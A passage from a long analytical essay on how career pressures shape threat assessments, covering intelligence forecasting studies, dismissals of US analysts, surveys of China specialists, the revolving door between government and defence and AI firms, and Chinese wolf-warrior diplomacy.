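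After Miller controlled for differences among the countries, the rate of false alarms was 38 percentage points lower in the 1960s and the rate of misses hardly changed. Ping-pong would have replaced the false alarms with misses. The share of judgements too vague to score was also slightly lower, so analysts did not reduce their errors by writing more vaguely. Almost all the improvement came in countries that the agencies had designated as intelligence targets in 1958, which suggests that extra attention helped.

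Miller credits learning from early failures, but neither an inquiry nor a purge seems to have forced it. An official post-mortem on the failure to detect Israel's programme in time was not finished until January 1961, when most of the improvement had already happened. Nor did the membership of the board that supervised the estimates change much between 1958 and 1960, while accuracy rose from 56 to 92 percent. (It had changed considerably the year before, and Miller has no comparable records for the junior analysts.)

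In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities, and 94 percent of their forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent. Their main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes changed ratings of 75 percent to 90 and 25 percent to 10, and adjusted the others in the same way, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

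The analysts were more timid on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Fear of blame would produce that pattern, but so would a professional habit of caution, which is how Mandel and Barnes interpret it. Mandel wrote in *Policy Options* that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. The analysts gave few probabilities near 50 percent, but would have given many if they had only wanted to be safe. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found underconfidence again in about 2,000 forecasts that used terms such as "likely".

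Finished reports therefore seem more cautious than officials' first reactions, which Friedman found badly overconfident. But underconfidence differs from dovishness, because an underconfident analyst underestimates the probability of likely attacks and overestimates the probability of unlikely ones. The Canadian study did not compare forecasts about threats with other forecasts, and it does not show that inquiries made the analysts cautious.

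### Why failures recur

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that inquiries promise more than reform can deliver. In his account, the worst failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts overlooking evidence, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies, including worst-case analysis and rewards or penalties for analysts, either take time that leaders don't have or cause new problems while solving old ones. Even a successful warning can look like a false alarm if the attacker calls off his plans because the defender has mobilised.

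The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had led a small team studying the Iraq failure, criticised the Iraq panels for the same faults they found in analysts. *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) argues that neither the investigators nor the agencies tested alternative hypotheses, compared cases or took account of negative evidence. Jervis thought political bias and hindsight had marred the investigations. He considered the inferences about Iraq reasonable given what analysts knew, and thought better methods would have made the estimates less certain without reversing them. If he was right, an analyst who follows every new rule can still be wrong and face another inquiry.

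Rovner (2012) argues instead that pressure from policymakers before the war corrupted the Iraq estimates. The Senate committee had found no evidence that officials pressed analysts to change their judgements. If Rovner is right, rules about sources and uncertainty address the wrong problem.

Half a century after the Agranat Commission, Israel suffered a very similar surprise when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an assault but had judged it beyond the group's ability. The army's investigations, published in February 2025, found that officers had long believed Hamas was deterred and wanted calm.

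This time many senior officers left before any national inquiry had reported. The head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, announced his resignation in April 2024, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, announced his in January 2025. In November 2025 an outside panel of retired officers judged several of the army's investigations inadequate. Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, then ended the reserve service of Haliva and several other commanders and reprimanded some who were still serving.

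Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu resisted a state commission, for which the president of the Supreme Court would choose the members. In December 2025 his coalition gave preliminary approval to a bill that would let politicians choose them. As in 1974, officers were the first to face consequences for the intelligence failure, and the politicians who had set policy towards Hamas had not yet faced an independent panel.

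### Dismissal without an inquiry

Intelligence officials can also be dismissed without an inquiry, which would at least have to identify an error. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, had recently concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting alleged members under an eighteenth-century wartime law. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

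In August 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, Kruse's analysts had made a preliminary assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, but Trump said the strikes had obliterated it. The only reason officials gave for the dismissal was a loss of confidence in Kruse.

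Nobody has proved that the assessments caused either dismissal, and the government published no finding that either assessment was wrong. But other analysts could easily infer that the assessments were the reason. The one on Venezuela was reassuring about a hostile government, while the one on Iran implied that a hostile state was still dangerous. An analyst who feared dismissal would have reason to agree with the president by sounding hawkish about Venezuela and reassuring about Iran.

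## Whether American experts and officials shade their views on China

After the dismissals of 2025, intelligence analysts could reasonably fear that an unwelcome judgement would end their careers. It is harder to establish whether people who work on national security change what they say, because anyone who hides an opinion from superiors may also hide it from a researcher. One study of American China specialists and their colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing what people said anonymously with what they said after giving their names.

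China is a good subject for such a study because the accepted view changed quickly. For decades most American specialists favoured engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade and international institutions. The first Trump administration replaced it with "strategic competition", and the Biden administration kept the new policy. People who had built their careers on engagement fell out of favour within a few years.

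### Answers with and without a name

For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) emailed 7,841 people listed on the websites of 102 American think tanks and similar organisations to invite them to take a survey, and 495 took part between August and October 2023. The researchers told a random half of the participants that their answers were anonymous, and asked the other half to enter their names, which only the researchers would see. If many people were hiding dovish opinions, the named group should have given more hawkish answers.

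The anonymous answers varied more than talk of a Washington consensus suggests. Over 90 percent opposed declaring a new Cold War, but nearly 60 percent wanted American forces to defend Taiwan against an invasion. About a quarter thought engagement had failed.

Giving a name made no clear difference overall. Named respondents were slightly more inclined to call China an enemy, but the difference could have been chance. Cerny and Truex had expected junior people to shift the most, partly because *Washington's Hawkish China Consensus Is Reaching a Point of No Return*, in World Politics Review, argues that young analysts trying to break into Washington's think tanks gain more from finding clever ways to carry out a consensus than from questioning it. But naming had no detectable effect on junior respondents. Named senior respondents rated China about five points lower on a 100-point scale of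 favourability, but the study compared 14 subgroups on three measures, so chance alone would produce about two results like that.

At the end of the survey, 108 people, or about 22 percent, said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Among these 108, those who had given their names were more hawkish than the anonymous ones, by roughly a quarter to half a point on five-point scales. They were more likely to call China an enemy, consider its military modernisation a serious threat, want rapid containment and favour defending Taiwan.

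This is the study's best evidence that people shade their views, but it is fragile. The researchers describe the subgroup analysis as exploratory, and each half of the subgroup had only about fifty people. The question about pressure also came after the request for a name, and that request may have influenced who answered yes. If it did, the named and anonymous people in the subgroup may already have differed in other ways.

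More people also abandoned the survey when it asked for their names, and those who left tended to view China more favourably. Cerny and Truex argue that this loss, which they put at about 10 percent of the sample, makes their estimates too small. That would be right if naming would have affected the people who left the most. But the loss could also make the estimates too large. Suppose each group starts with 50 doves who score 2 on a five-point scale and 50 hawks who score 4, so that both groups average 3. If 20 doves leave the named group, its average rises to 3.25, although nobody has changed an answer. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but only in characteristics they had measured.

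The survey's response rate was 6.3 percent, and just 11 percent of respondents leaned Republican. Only 15 respondents, or 3 percent, worked for the government at the time, although 43 percent had some government experience, so the survey is much better evidence about think tanks than about agencies.

The study also applied only mild pressure. Respondents' names went to two academics rather than to a future employer. Both academics are Democrats publicly known for less confrontational views on China, so anyone who wanted to please them would have sounded more dovish. The lack of an overall effect doesn't show that the same people would speak freely at a congressional hearing.

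The draft dates from December 2024 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Truex was still presenting it in March 2026, according to the Rutgers event notice *Under Pressure* (2026).

### Hawkflation and the language of threat

Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 people, most of them with expertise in East Asia. One called the habit of sounding tougher than one is "hawkflation" and guessed that colleagues exaggerated their hawkishness by about two points on a ten-point scale. The exaggeration appeared more in general talk about China than in positions on specific issues.

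More often, people kept their recommendations and changed how they introduced them. A specialist who wanted more talks with Beijing would begin by saying that China was a serious challenge and that national security came first, then argue for the talks. The researchers call this discourse mirroring, and hawks did not report having to do it. One interviewee compared mirroring to arguing with a spouse, where it helps to repeat the other person's complaint before making your own. Some organisations avoided the word "engagement", especially with members of Congress.

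The sociologist David McCourt came across the same problem while classifying China specialists. He planned to call one group the "new engagers", but its members begged him to choose another name, according to a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations profile of the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss. He settled on "competitive coexisters".

Most of these specialists do think China is a challenge, so they can mirror their colleagues' language without lying. But mirroring can still mislead listeners about what their colleagues believe. Cerny, quoted in The Wire China, said that when everyone uses more confrontational language, people may seem to hold more confrontational views than they do. Specialists may then feel more isolated than they are and adopt even more of that language. The study suggests that this happens but acknowledges that it is hard to prove.

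Open censorship seems to have been rare. One respondent said that senior people at a think tank pressed an author to present China as a greater threat than the author believed it to be, but the author did not make the changes. Most interviewees felt able to speak frankly at work, partly because they had chosen employers who shared their outlook.

About 34 percent of the least hawkish quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16 percent of the most hawkish quarter. Interviewees said that people who hoped to serve in government chose their words more carefully than others, while those near retirement felt little pressure. Chinese Americans described having their loyalty questioned. Suspicions of disloyalty also ended careers in the State Department in the 1950s.

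The draft's abstract overstates how common hawkish pressure was. It says that roughly a quarter of respondents noted such pressure, but the 22 percent who answered yes included people pressed in either direction. About 75 of them described the pressure, and in 60 cases it was to be more hawkish. If the others who answered yes had similar experiences, about 17 percent of the sample had faced hawkish pressure themselves or had a colleague who did.

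The penalty in these accounts also differs from the one in the threshold model. The interviewees mostly feared seeming naive or compromised, rather than being blamed for a missed threat. An official can lose standing for sounding soft even if events prove him right, so a good record of predictions gives little protection.

One case comes closer to the fear of missing a real threat. An interviewee recalled a campaign to stop American cities from buying Chinese-made metro cars because they might carry spying equipment. The interviewee thought this unlikely, since China had many easier ways to spy, but could not say it was impossible. Fallows described the same incentive for politicians to warn about terrorism rather than play it down.

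Dissent did not always damage a career. After a year as an adviser at the State Department, Weiss published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2022 criticising the fixation on China as a threat. The essay made her one of the best-known critics of the new policy, and conference invitations followed. But she was a professor at Cornell, so her salary did not depend on Washington's approval. Susan Thornton, a retired diplomat, called her "extremely brave", which suggests that others in the field saw her dissent as risky.

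### Former officials and outside experts

A survey from December 2022 suggests that many hawkish officials mean what they say. If they were only pretending, their views should look more like everyone else's in a survey than in their public statements. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, compared 255 policymakers who had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump with think-tank researchers, academics and the public. They asked all four groups whether the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad, threatened American interests. On a scale from 0 to 6, the policymakers rated the threat an average of 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other groups did.

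Many of these people no longer had a superior to please, although some may have hoped to return to government. As with the presidential advisers Jost and colleagues studied, it isn't clear whether they were hawkish before they took office. They may also have read secret reports that justified their concern. The survey covered one Chinese programme, not China's military.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed most among policymakers, the group that had been closest to power. The gap between the parties was 1.05 points among policymakers but only 0.28 points among the public. This is evidence against strong pressure to conform, which should have brought officials' answers closer together.

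Training seems to matter as well. Among think-tank researchers, those who called themselves security experts rated the threat about half a point higher than the others. East Asia experts rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than those without that expertise. Lin and Ralston attribute this to professional socialisation, the process by which people in a field learn what to notice. Security experts tend to see China through the history of European wars between great powers, while regional experts know more about the domestic reasons for what Beijing does. Both groups can misjudge China. A regional expert, for example, may focus so closely on the domestic politics behind a port project that he overlooks the influence China gains from it.

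In the same survey, some respondents read one of three reassuring statements from China's foreign minister. A statement that China was restructuring African countries' debts lowered think-tank researchers' threat rating by half a point. None of the statements reassured the policymakers, and an appeal to fairness raised their rating by about a quarter of a point. Officials might react this way because they fear blame, but anyone who distrusted the minister might react the same way.

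### Errors of judgement

Kahneman and Renshon list seven errors of judgement that they think favour hawks. People blame a rival's hostile acts on its character, overrate their own chances of success, and assume that others can see their peaceful intentions. They value what they give up more than what they gain, and they gamble to avoid a certain loss. They refuse a concession because it might help the rival in a future war, as though that war were certain. They also think less of a proposal just because a rival made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

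Most of these errors affect leaders deciding whether to fight or bargain more than analysts estimating a threat. In a war game that Kahneman and Renshon describe, players who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. A leader who overrates his own side's chances is underrating the enemy, so a hawkish policy can accompany a threat estimate that is too low.

In another experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the other players' intentions became more suspicious of them and more confident in their mistaken judgements. The same effect could make people who study Beijing for a living the most suspicious of it, but the East Asia experts in Lin and Ralston's survey were less worried than other respondents. Their knowledge of the country may offset the effect.

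Critics have also questioned whether the errors favour hawks. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), the journalist Matthew Continetti replied that doves make them just as often. He argued that hawks take a rival's hostility at face value, while doves do the same with its docility. If he is right, the errors would drive the two camps further apart without giving either an advantage. History can't easily settle the matter, according to American Heritage, because conflicts from different periods are hard to compare.

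Agencies usually give important judgements to groups, whose members might catch each other's mistakes. The political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Carly Wayne and two colleagues tested this in three large experiments on reactive devaluation (discounting an offer because a rival made it), gambling to avoid losses, and assuming that harmful acts were intentional. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether one member was in charge or all had an equal say. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne says in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea. The participants had no careers at stake, so their errors did not come from fear of a superior.

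Real officials make errors of judgement too. Jeffrey Friedman found overconfidence in 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials studying at four military colleges and schools. In most classes, more than 90 percent of the officials took part, so the results don't depend on a few volunteers. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true about 57 percent of the time, while those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time.

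The officials were also prone to false positives, which in this study means believing false statements, whether or not they concern a threat. For example, Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 questions reversed in this way, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent instead of 100.

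An official with this habit would overrate the chance that China will invade Taiwan by a given date, but would also overrate the chance that the Taiwan Strait will stay peaceful if asked about that instead. The habit inflates threats only when agencies ask mostly about threats, which intelligence agencies have good reason to do. Friedman suggests that the habit may contribute to threat inflation, but he did not test this.

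Some of the officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average squared error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not get this training. Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution. They would still have done better by answering 50 percent to every question, which gives an error of 0.250.

Other training has had mixed results. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon describes an exercise in which negotiators who learned about overconfidence became less overconfident and did better. A similar attempt to warn people against blaming others' behaviour on their character made them more prone to that error.

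The officials Friedman studied answered a classroom survey in return for private feedback, so most of their errors probably had nothing to do with blame. Career pressure may affect finished reports, which colleagues and superiors review, more than the first guesses he measured.

### When the hawks lost influence

Trump's second term is a rough test of what officials fear, because the president's wishes changed while China remained a rival. In 2025, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, The Japan Times reported that advocates of a tougher China policy feared losing influence inside the administration. Trump wanted a trade deal, and the technology industry had gained influence with him.

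In *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2026) quotes a Politico report that, by April 2026, officials were under orders not to upset the truce that followed the American and Chinese leaders' meeting in South Korea. According to Politico, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff, enforced the order. A former Trump official said that people in the bureaucracy were "walking on eggshells". All of the report's sources were anonymous.

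Politico named Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, and Elbridge Colby, an under secretary of defence, as officials who had historically wanted a more aggressive policy. Both still held their posts when the article appeared, so their cases are evidence that hawks lost arguments, but not that anyone lost a job for being hawkish. Losing an argument is a much lighter penalty than the China hands suffered.

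Still, the reversal is hard to explain if officials fear only looking soft. Bureaucrats who kept quiet to protect a truce were avoiding the president's displeasure, as Prendergast's model of yes-men would predict. Cerny and Truex had already found signs of this before Trump's return. A few respondents had felt pressure to tone down their criticism of China, and one described an unwritten expectation in international development work that people would support cooperation with Beijing. Some interviewees recalled that the hawks had been the ones marginalized during the free-trade era.

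But the president isn't the only person who can affect a career. An appointee who may leave in two years has to satisfy the current White House, while a 30-year-old analyst also has to think about Congress, the foundations that fund think tanks, and future presidents. If most of them prefer toughness, sounding soft remains a long-term career risk even when the current president wants a truce. Repeating the naming experiment during the truce would help show which fear is stronger. People hoping for a job in the administration should sound more accommodating under their own names if they mainly want to please the president, and more hawkish if they mainly fear a reputation for softness.

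Officials carrying out the softer policy still seemed to care about looking tough. At a trade meeting in Washington that month, Drezner, a critic of the administration, asked a senior official why it pressed European allies harder than it pressed China. The official became defensive and insisted that Trump had been very tough on China. His main evidence was that his Chinese counterpart had called him a tough negotiator.

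## Later employment in defence and AI firms

An official's career can depend on future employers as well as on the president, who can dismiss him. Many people move between government posts and the firms that the government buys from or oversees, a pattern Americans call the revolving door. If those firms prefer to hire hawks, an official has a reason to sound hawkish even if nobody would blame him for sounding soft.

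### Four explanations for one career

An admiral might report that a rival's submarines are getting more dangerous, recommend buying more sonar, then retire and join a company that makes sonar. He may have exaggerated the threat in the hope of getting a job. If so, his reports should have become more alarming as he neared retirement or when sonar makers were hiring, while reports by colleagues who saw the same intelligence but had no plans to leave should have changed little.

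But the company may have picked him because he already believed in sonar, in which case he would have written similar reports ten years earlier. Or it may have hired him for his friends in the navy, whatever he wrote. He should then become less valuable to it when those friends retire.

Influence can also run the other way, as when a sonar executive takes a navy post and sincerely believes that the navy needs more sonar. A researcher could detect this by comparing his decisions with his predecessor's and checking whether he also favours sonar makers in which he has never had a stake.

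Only the admiral who hopes for a job is slanting his advice to help his career. But if younger officers notice that companies hire people who believe in sonar, some of them may start to sound like believers too. The company profits from alarm about submarines, but not from warnings about hazards it sells nothing to address. The revolving door could therefore draw attention towards rivals even if nobody fears blame.

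### How many officials move

Few defence officials go on to work for a large contractor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 of these firms in 2021. In 2019 they employed 1,718 former senior officials and acquisition officials (who manage the buying of weapons and services) who had left the Defense Department since 2014. That was 1.7 percent of the 100,660 such officials who had left. The share was higher among all other former staff, at 2.5 percent. Only 102 of the 1,718 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians, according to *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021). The count does not include anyone who joined a smaller firm or an investment fund.

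Most of the highest-ranking officers do go to work for the arms industry after they retire. *March of the Four–Stars*, a report Fisher co-wrote for the Quincy Institute, found that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023, or 81 percent, did so. The report defined such work broadly. *Majority of Retired 4-Star Officers Got Jobs in Defense Industry* (2023) lists board members, advisers, consultants, lobbyists and people at financial firms that invest in defence. The Quincy Institute wants a more restrained foreign policy, but its count is easy to check because it covers only 32 officers.

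A four-star officer has no higher rank to hope for, so the prospect of a later job may be their strongest career incentive. A mid-level analyst probably cares more about the next promotion. Neither count covers the State Department or the CIA.

An earlier GAO report found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006. GAO estimated that at least 422 of them, about one in six, could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and that at least nine could have worked on contracts they had overseen.

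Other counts include politicians as well as officials. In 2018 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the 20 largest contractors had hired at least 645 former senior officials, officers, members of Congress and senior congressional staff. Nearly 90 percent had become lobbyists, according to the group's *New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors*.

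Mecklin (2026), in *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition*, traced links between defence firms and the two congressional committees that oversee the armed forces. He named 21 former members and 10 former senior staff who had joined defence firms or become lobbyists in the past decade, according to Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*. One was Mike Gallagher, who led the House committee on competition with China before becoming an executive at Palantir, a data-analysis firm that sells to the military. Gallagher had been a hawk on China for years, so selection (hawks ending up at defence firms) explains his move at least as well as ambition (officials taking hawkish positions to get such jobs).

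Mecklin called his report the most direct explanation he had seen of why the defence budget always goes up, but the budget fell in the 1990s, when generals were also retiring to contractors. The 31 moves show that firms value these people, but not how any of them voted or what they advised while in office.

### Investors, start-ups and AI laboratories

Departing Pentagon officials used to join big weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, but a *New York Times* investigation, excerpted on Slashdot, found that they were increasingly joining venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. Venture investment in defence technology nearly doubled from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). A former official with a stake in a drone start-up can become rich if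 the Pentagon buys more drones, while a salaried executive would earn much the same either way.

Investors and technology executives have moved into government too. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. In the summer of 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

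Some people work for the military and a technology firm at the same time. In June 2025 the U.S. Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another AI company. Three more joined in June 2026. The first group influenced work on munitions supply, autonomous systems and defences against drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

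The 2026 recruits must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, take ethics training and disclose their finances. The Army was still reviewing their disclosures and had given them no projects, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*. Sankar argued in an October 2024 essay that the threat from China required faster military buying and fewer rules. He held that view before he had any Army rank, so he is an example of industry opinion entering government.

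AI laboratories have hired from the top of the security agencies. General Paul Nakasone ran both the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the military's Cyber Command until early 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee (Fortune, 2024). The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry by August 2026, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) urges a future Democratic administration not to reappoint them to senior posts. The group counts chip makers, lobbyists and consultancies as part of the industry, and many of the officials had not worked on security.

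In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier. In office he had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software, which OpenAI sells. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a business professor who thinks the company wants to strengthen its relationship with government agencies. If so, OpenAI hired him for access, but ambition and selection fit the facts equally well.

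Driscoll had reportedly clashed with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over promotions and modernisation. The revolving door can also make dissent easier, because an official who can find a good job within two months has less to fear from quarrelling with a superior. By contrast, Davies, the China specialist, ended up making furniture in Peru after his dismissal.

The venture capitalist David Sacks was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency after his appointment, according to Weiss's *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (2025). He left the post because he had used all 130 days he was allowed as a temporary employee, and became co-chair of the president's science council, according to Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026).

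Sacks kept his influence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that he changed an executive order on reviewing new AI models before endorsing it. The final version was softer than the White House's first proposal, and asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine models for 30 days before release. He may have wanted a lighter order because he invests in technology or because he thinks regulation is harmful. Selling the cryptocurrency removed one financial stake but did not change his opinions.

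Industry influence of this kind can lead officials who worry about a rival state to neglect AI risk. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told the Bulletin that leading AI companies present too much regulation as a national security liability. An official who accepts that argument can favour lighter rules on AI and still look tough on China.

### Cooling-off periods and recusal

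American law restricts what former officials may do for an employer more than which employer they may join. They may never represent a company before the government on a particular contract or case in which they were personally and substantially involved. For two years after leaving, they also may not represent a company on a contract or case that was pending under their responsibility in their last year. For one year, senior officials may not contact their old department to influence it on a company's behalf, according to *Post Government Employment*, a guide from the federal housing department (HUD). This ban lasts two years for cabinet secretaries and a few others.

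A 2017 law added a ban on lobbying the Defense Department that lasts two years for three- and four-star officers and their civilian equivalents, and one year for lower-ranking generals and admirals, as Crowell & Moring's *Is the Revolving Door Sticking?* (2018) explains. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen the law, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*.

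Serving officials must recuse themselves from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. The duty begins with the negotiations, so it doesn't cover an official who hopes to impress several possible employers but hasn't spoken to any of them. The White House can waive the rule against working on matters that affect an official's own investments, as it did for Sacks in 2025.

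The rules cover contracts much better than judgements about threats. An assessment of China's navy names no company, so officials would not normally have to recuse themselves from writing one, or avoid the subject after joining a shipbuilder. Most former officials can also join a contractor immediately and explain to their new colleagues how the Pentagon decides what to buy.

Rules for departing officials also don't help much when someone serves the government and industry at the same time. Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee, sits on a national commission on the future of the navy. He is also a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes unmanned vessels, and the commission plans to consider wider use of unmanned systems.

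### Whether officials change their decisions

The best evidence comes from civilian agencies, where researchers can count decisions and see whom they benefited. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other prospective employers, especially in years when those firms were hiring. If firms were only choosing examiners who were already lenient, an examiner's leniency would not rise and fall with the firms' hiring, so the examiners seem to have been doing favours in the hope of a job.

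Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the prospect of a job at a private law firm seemed to encourage tougher enforcement, perhaps because a lawyer who wins hard cases is worth more to future clients, though there was some sign of leniency in Washington. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private firms when enforcement was intense, which also suggests that firms were paying for expertise.

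Lobbyists earn measurably more when they have access to serving politicians. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24 percent, although their knowledge of policy had not changed.

Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) found that a company's share price rose more than usual when the president chose one of its former employees for a senior Pentagon post. Investors evidently expected the company to benefit, but a share price can't show whether they expected favours or a sympathetic hearing, or whether they were right.

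None of these studies measured whether an official exaggerated a threat. A favour to a patent applicant helps that applicant, whereas alarm about submarines helps every sonar maker, so no single company has much reason to reward the admiral who raised the alarm unless it expects to win most of the orders. Later employment is therefore more likely to distort a contract than an intelligence estimate. It may still affect what senior officers recommend buying, and they may then look for threats that justify the purchase.

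### Expertise, and what AI firms reward

Defenders of the revolving door say that the government can't understand new technology without people who have built it. In 2021 the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, called for more "cross-pollination", with people moving between technology companies and government (The Intercept, 2021). The argument is strong in the case of AI, because much of the knowledge of the most advanced systems is inside the companies that make them, but it is weaker as a defence of a retired general who lobbies his former subordinates.

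AI companies also don't all want the same thing from the government. Anthropic courted national-security officials more aggressively than its rivals did, but it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, and its head of robotics resigned in protest. Both companies' chief executives have since called for slower development of the most advanced AI, although OpenAI still sells to the military. Meanwhile, a chipmaker that hopes to sell to China gains from better relations with Beijing.

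An ambitious official therefore can't please every possible employer by sounding hawkish. Some employers even reward concern about a diffuse hazard. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a small team. The team's subjects include catastrophic risk and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

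In the threshold model, suppose that giving a warning improves an official's job prospects by 0.5 units, whether or not the warning proves right. The threshold for warning then falls from 5 percent to 2.5 for the official who covers the rival, and from 78 percent to 39 for the one who covers the diffuse hazard. Jobs for people who worry about AI could therefore correct some of the neglect. But an official who hopes to join a particular laboratory might warn about AI in general and be lenient towards that laboratory's models, much as the patent examiners were towards their future employers.

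Paul Christiano's career shows how hard it is for the government to keep expertise while avoiding conflicts of interest. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on preventing misalignment. He later helped the government test advanced models at the Commerce Department centre then called CAISI. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, and its safety and security committee, while remaining an adviser at the centre. He agreed to recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he could no longer help the government with testing.

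## Career incentives of Chinese officials towards the United States

Chinese officials also have careers to protect, and the Communist Party controls all senior appointments. From about 2019 to 2021, Chinese diplomats became notorious for publicly insulting foreign critics. Many observers thought the diplomats were hoping for promotion, but this is hard to prove because the Party does not publish its reasons for promoting or removing officials.

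### Wolf-warrior diplomacy

The foreign press named the new style "wolf-warrior diplomacy" after a series of Chinese action films with Rambo-like heroes, according to The Wire China's *China's Wolfpack* (2021). In 2019 the Chinese ambassador to Sweden told a radio station, "We treat our friends with fine wine, but for our enemies we have shotguns." Two years later the ambassador to France said he was honoured to be called a wolf warrior.

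*Have China's Wolf Warriors Gone Extinct?* (Jost 2024) presents evidence that the change was real, citing research showing that the share of hostile answers at foreign ministry press conferences roughly doubled between 2017 and 2020. Chinese diplomats opened more than 100 Twitter accounts in 2018 and 2019.

Most Chinese diplomats on Twitter did not use their accounts to insult anyone. *China's Wolf Warriors Aren't the Majority of the Pack* (The Diplomat, 2022) reports that only about 5 percent of their tweets were combative and most were positive in tone. Sullivan, Struve and Wang (2025) coded 3,846 tweets from 2017 to 2022 and identified five recurring styles, including Informer, Promoter and Provoker. Scobell, Li and McFarland (*Who Are China's Diplomats?*, 2026) studied 169 ambassadors and concluded that "wolf warrior" describes a tactic the Party has long used, not a new type of diplomat.

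### An older fear of seeming disloyal

The journalist Peter Martin used diplomats' memoirs to write a history of China's foreign service, which he discussed in Carnegie Council's *China's Civilian Army* (2021). Zhou Enlai, the first foreign minister, wanted his diplomats to behave like soldiers in civilian clothes. He had them meet foreigners in pairs, so that each could report on the other. Many of the first ambassadors were army officers with no diplomatic experience, in part because the Party trusted them.

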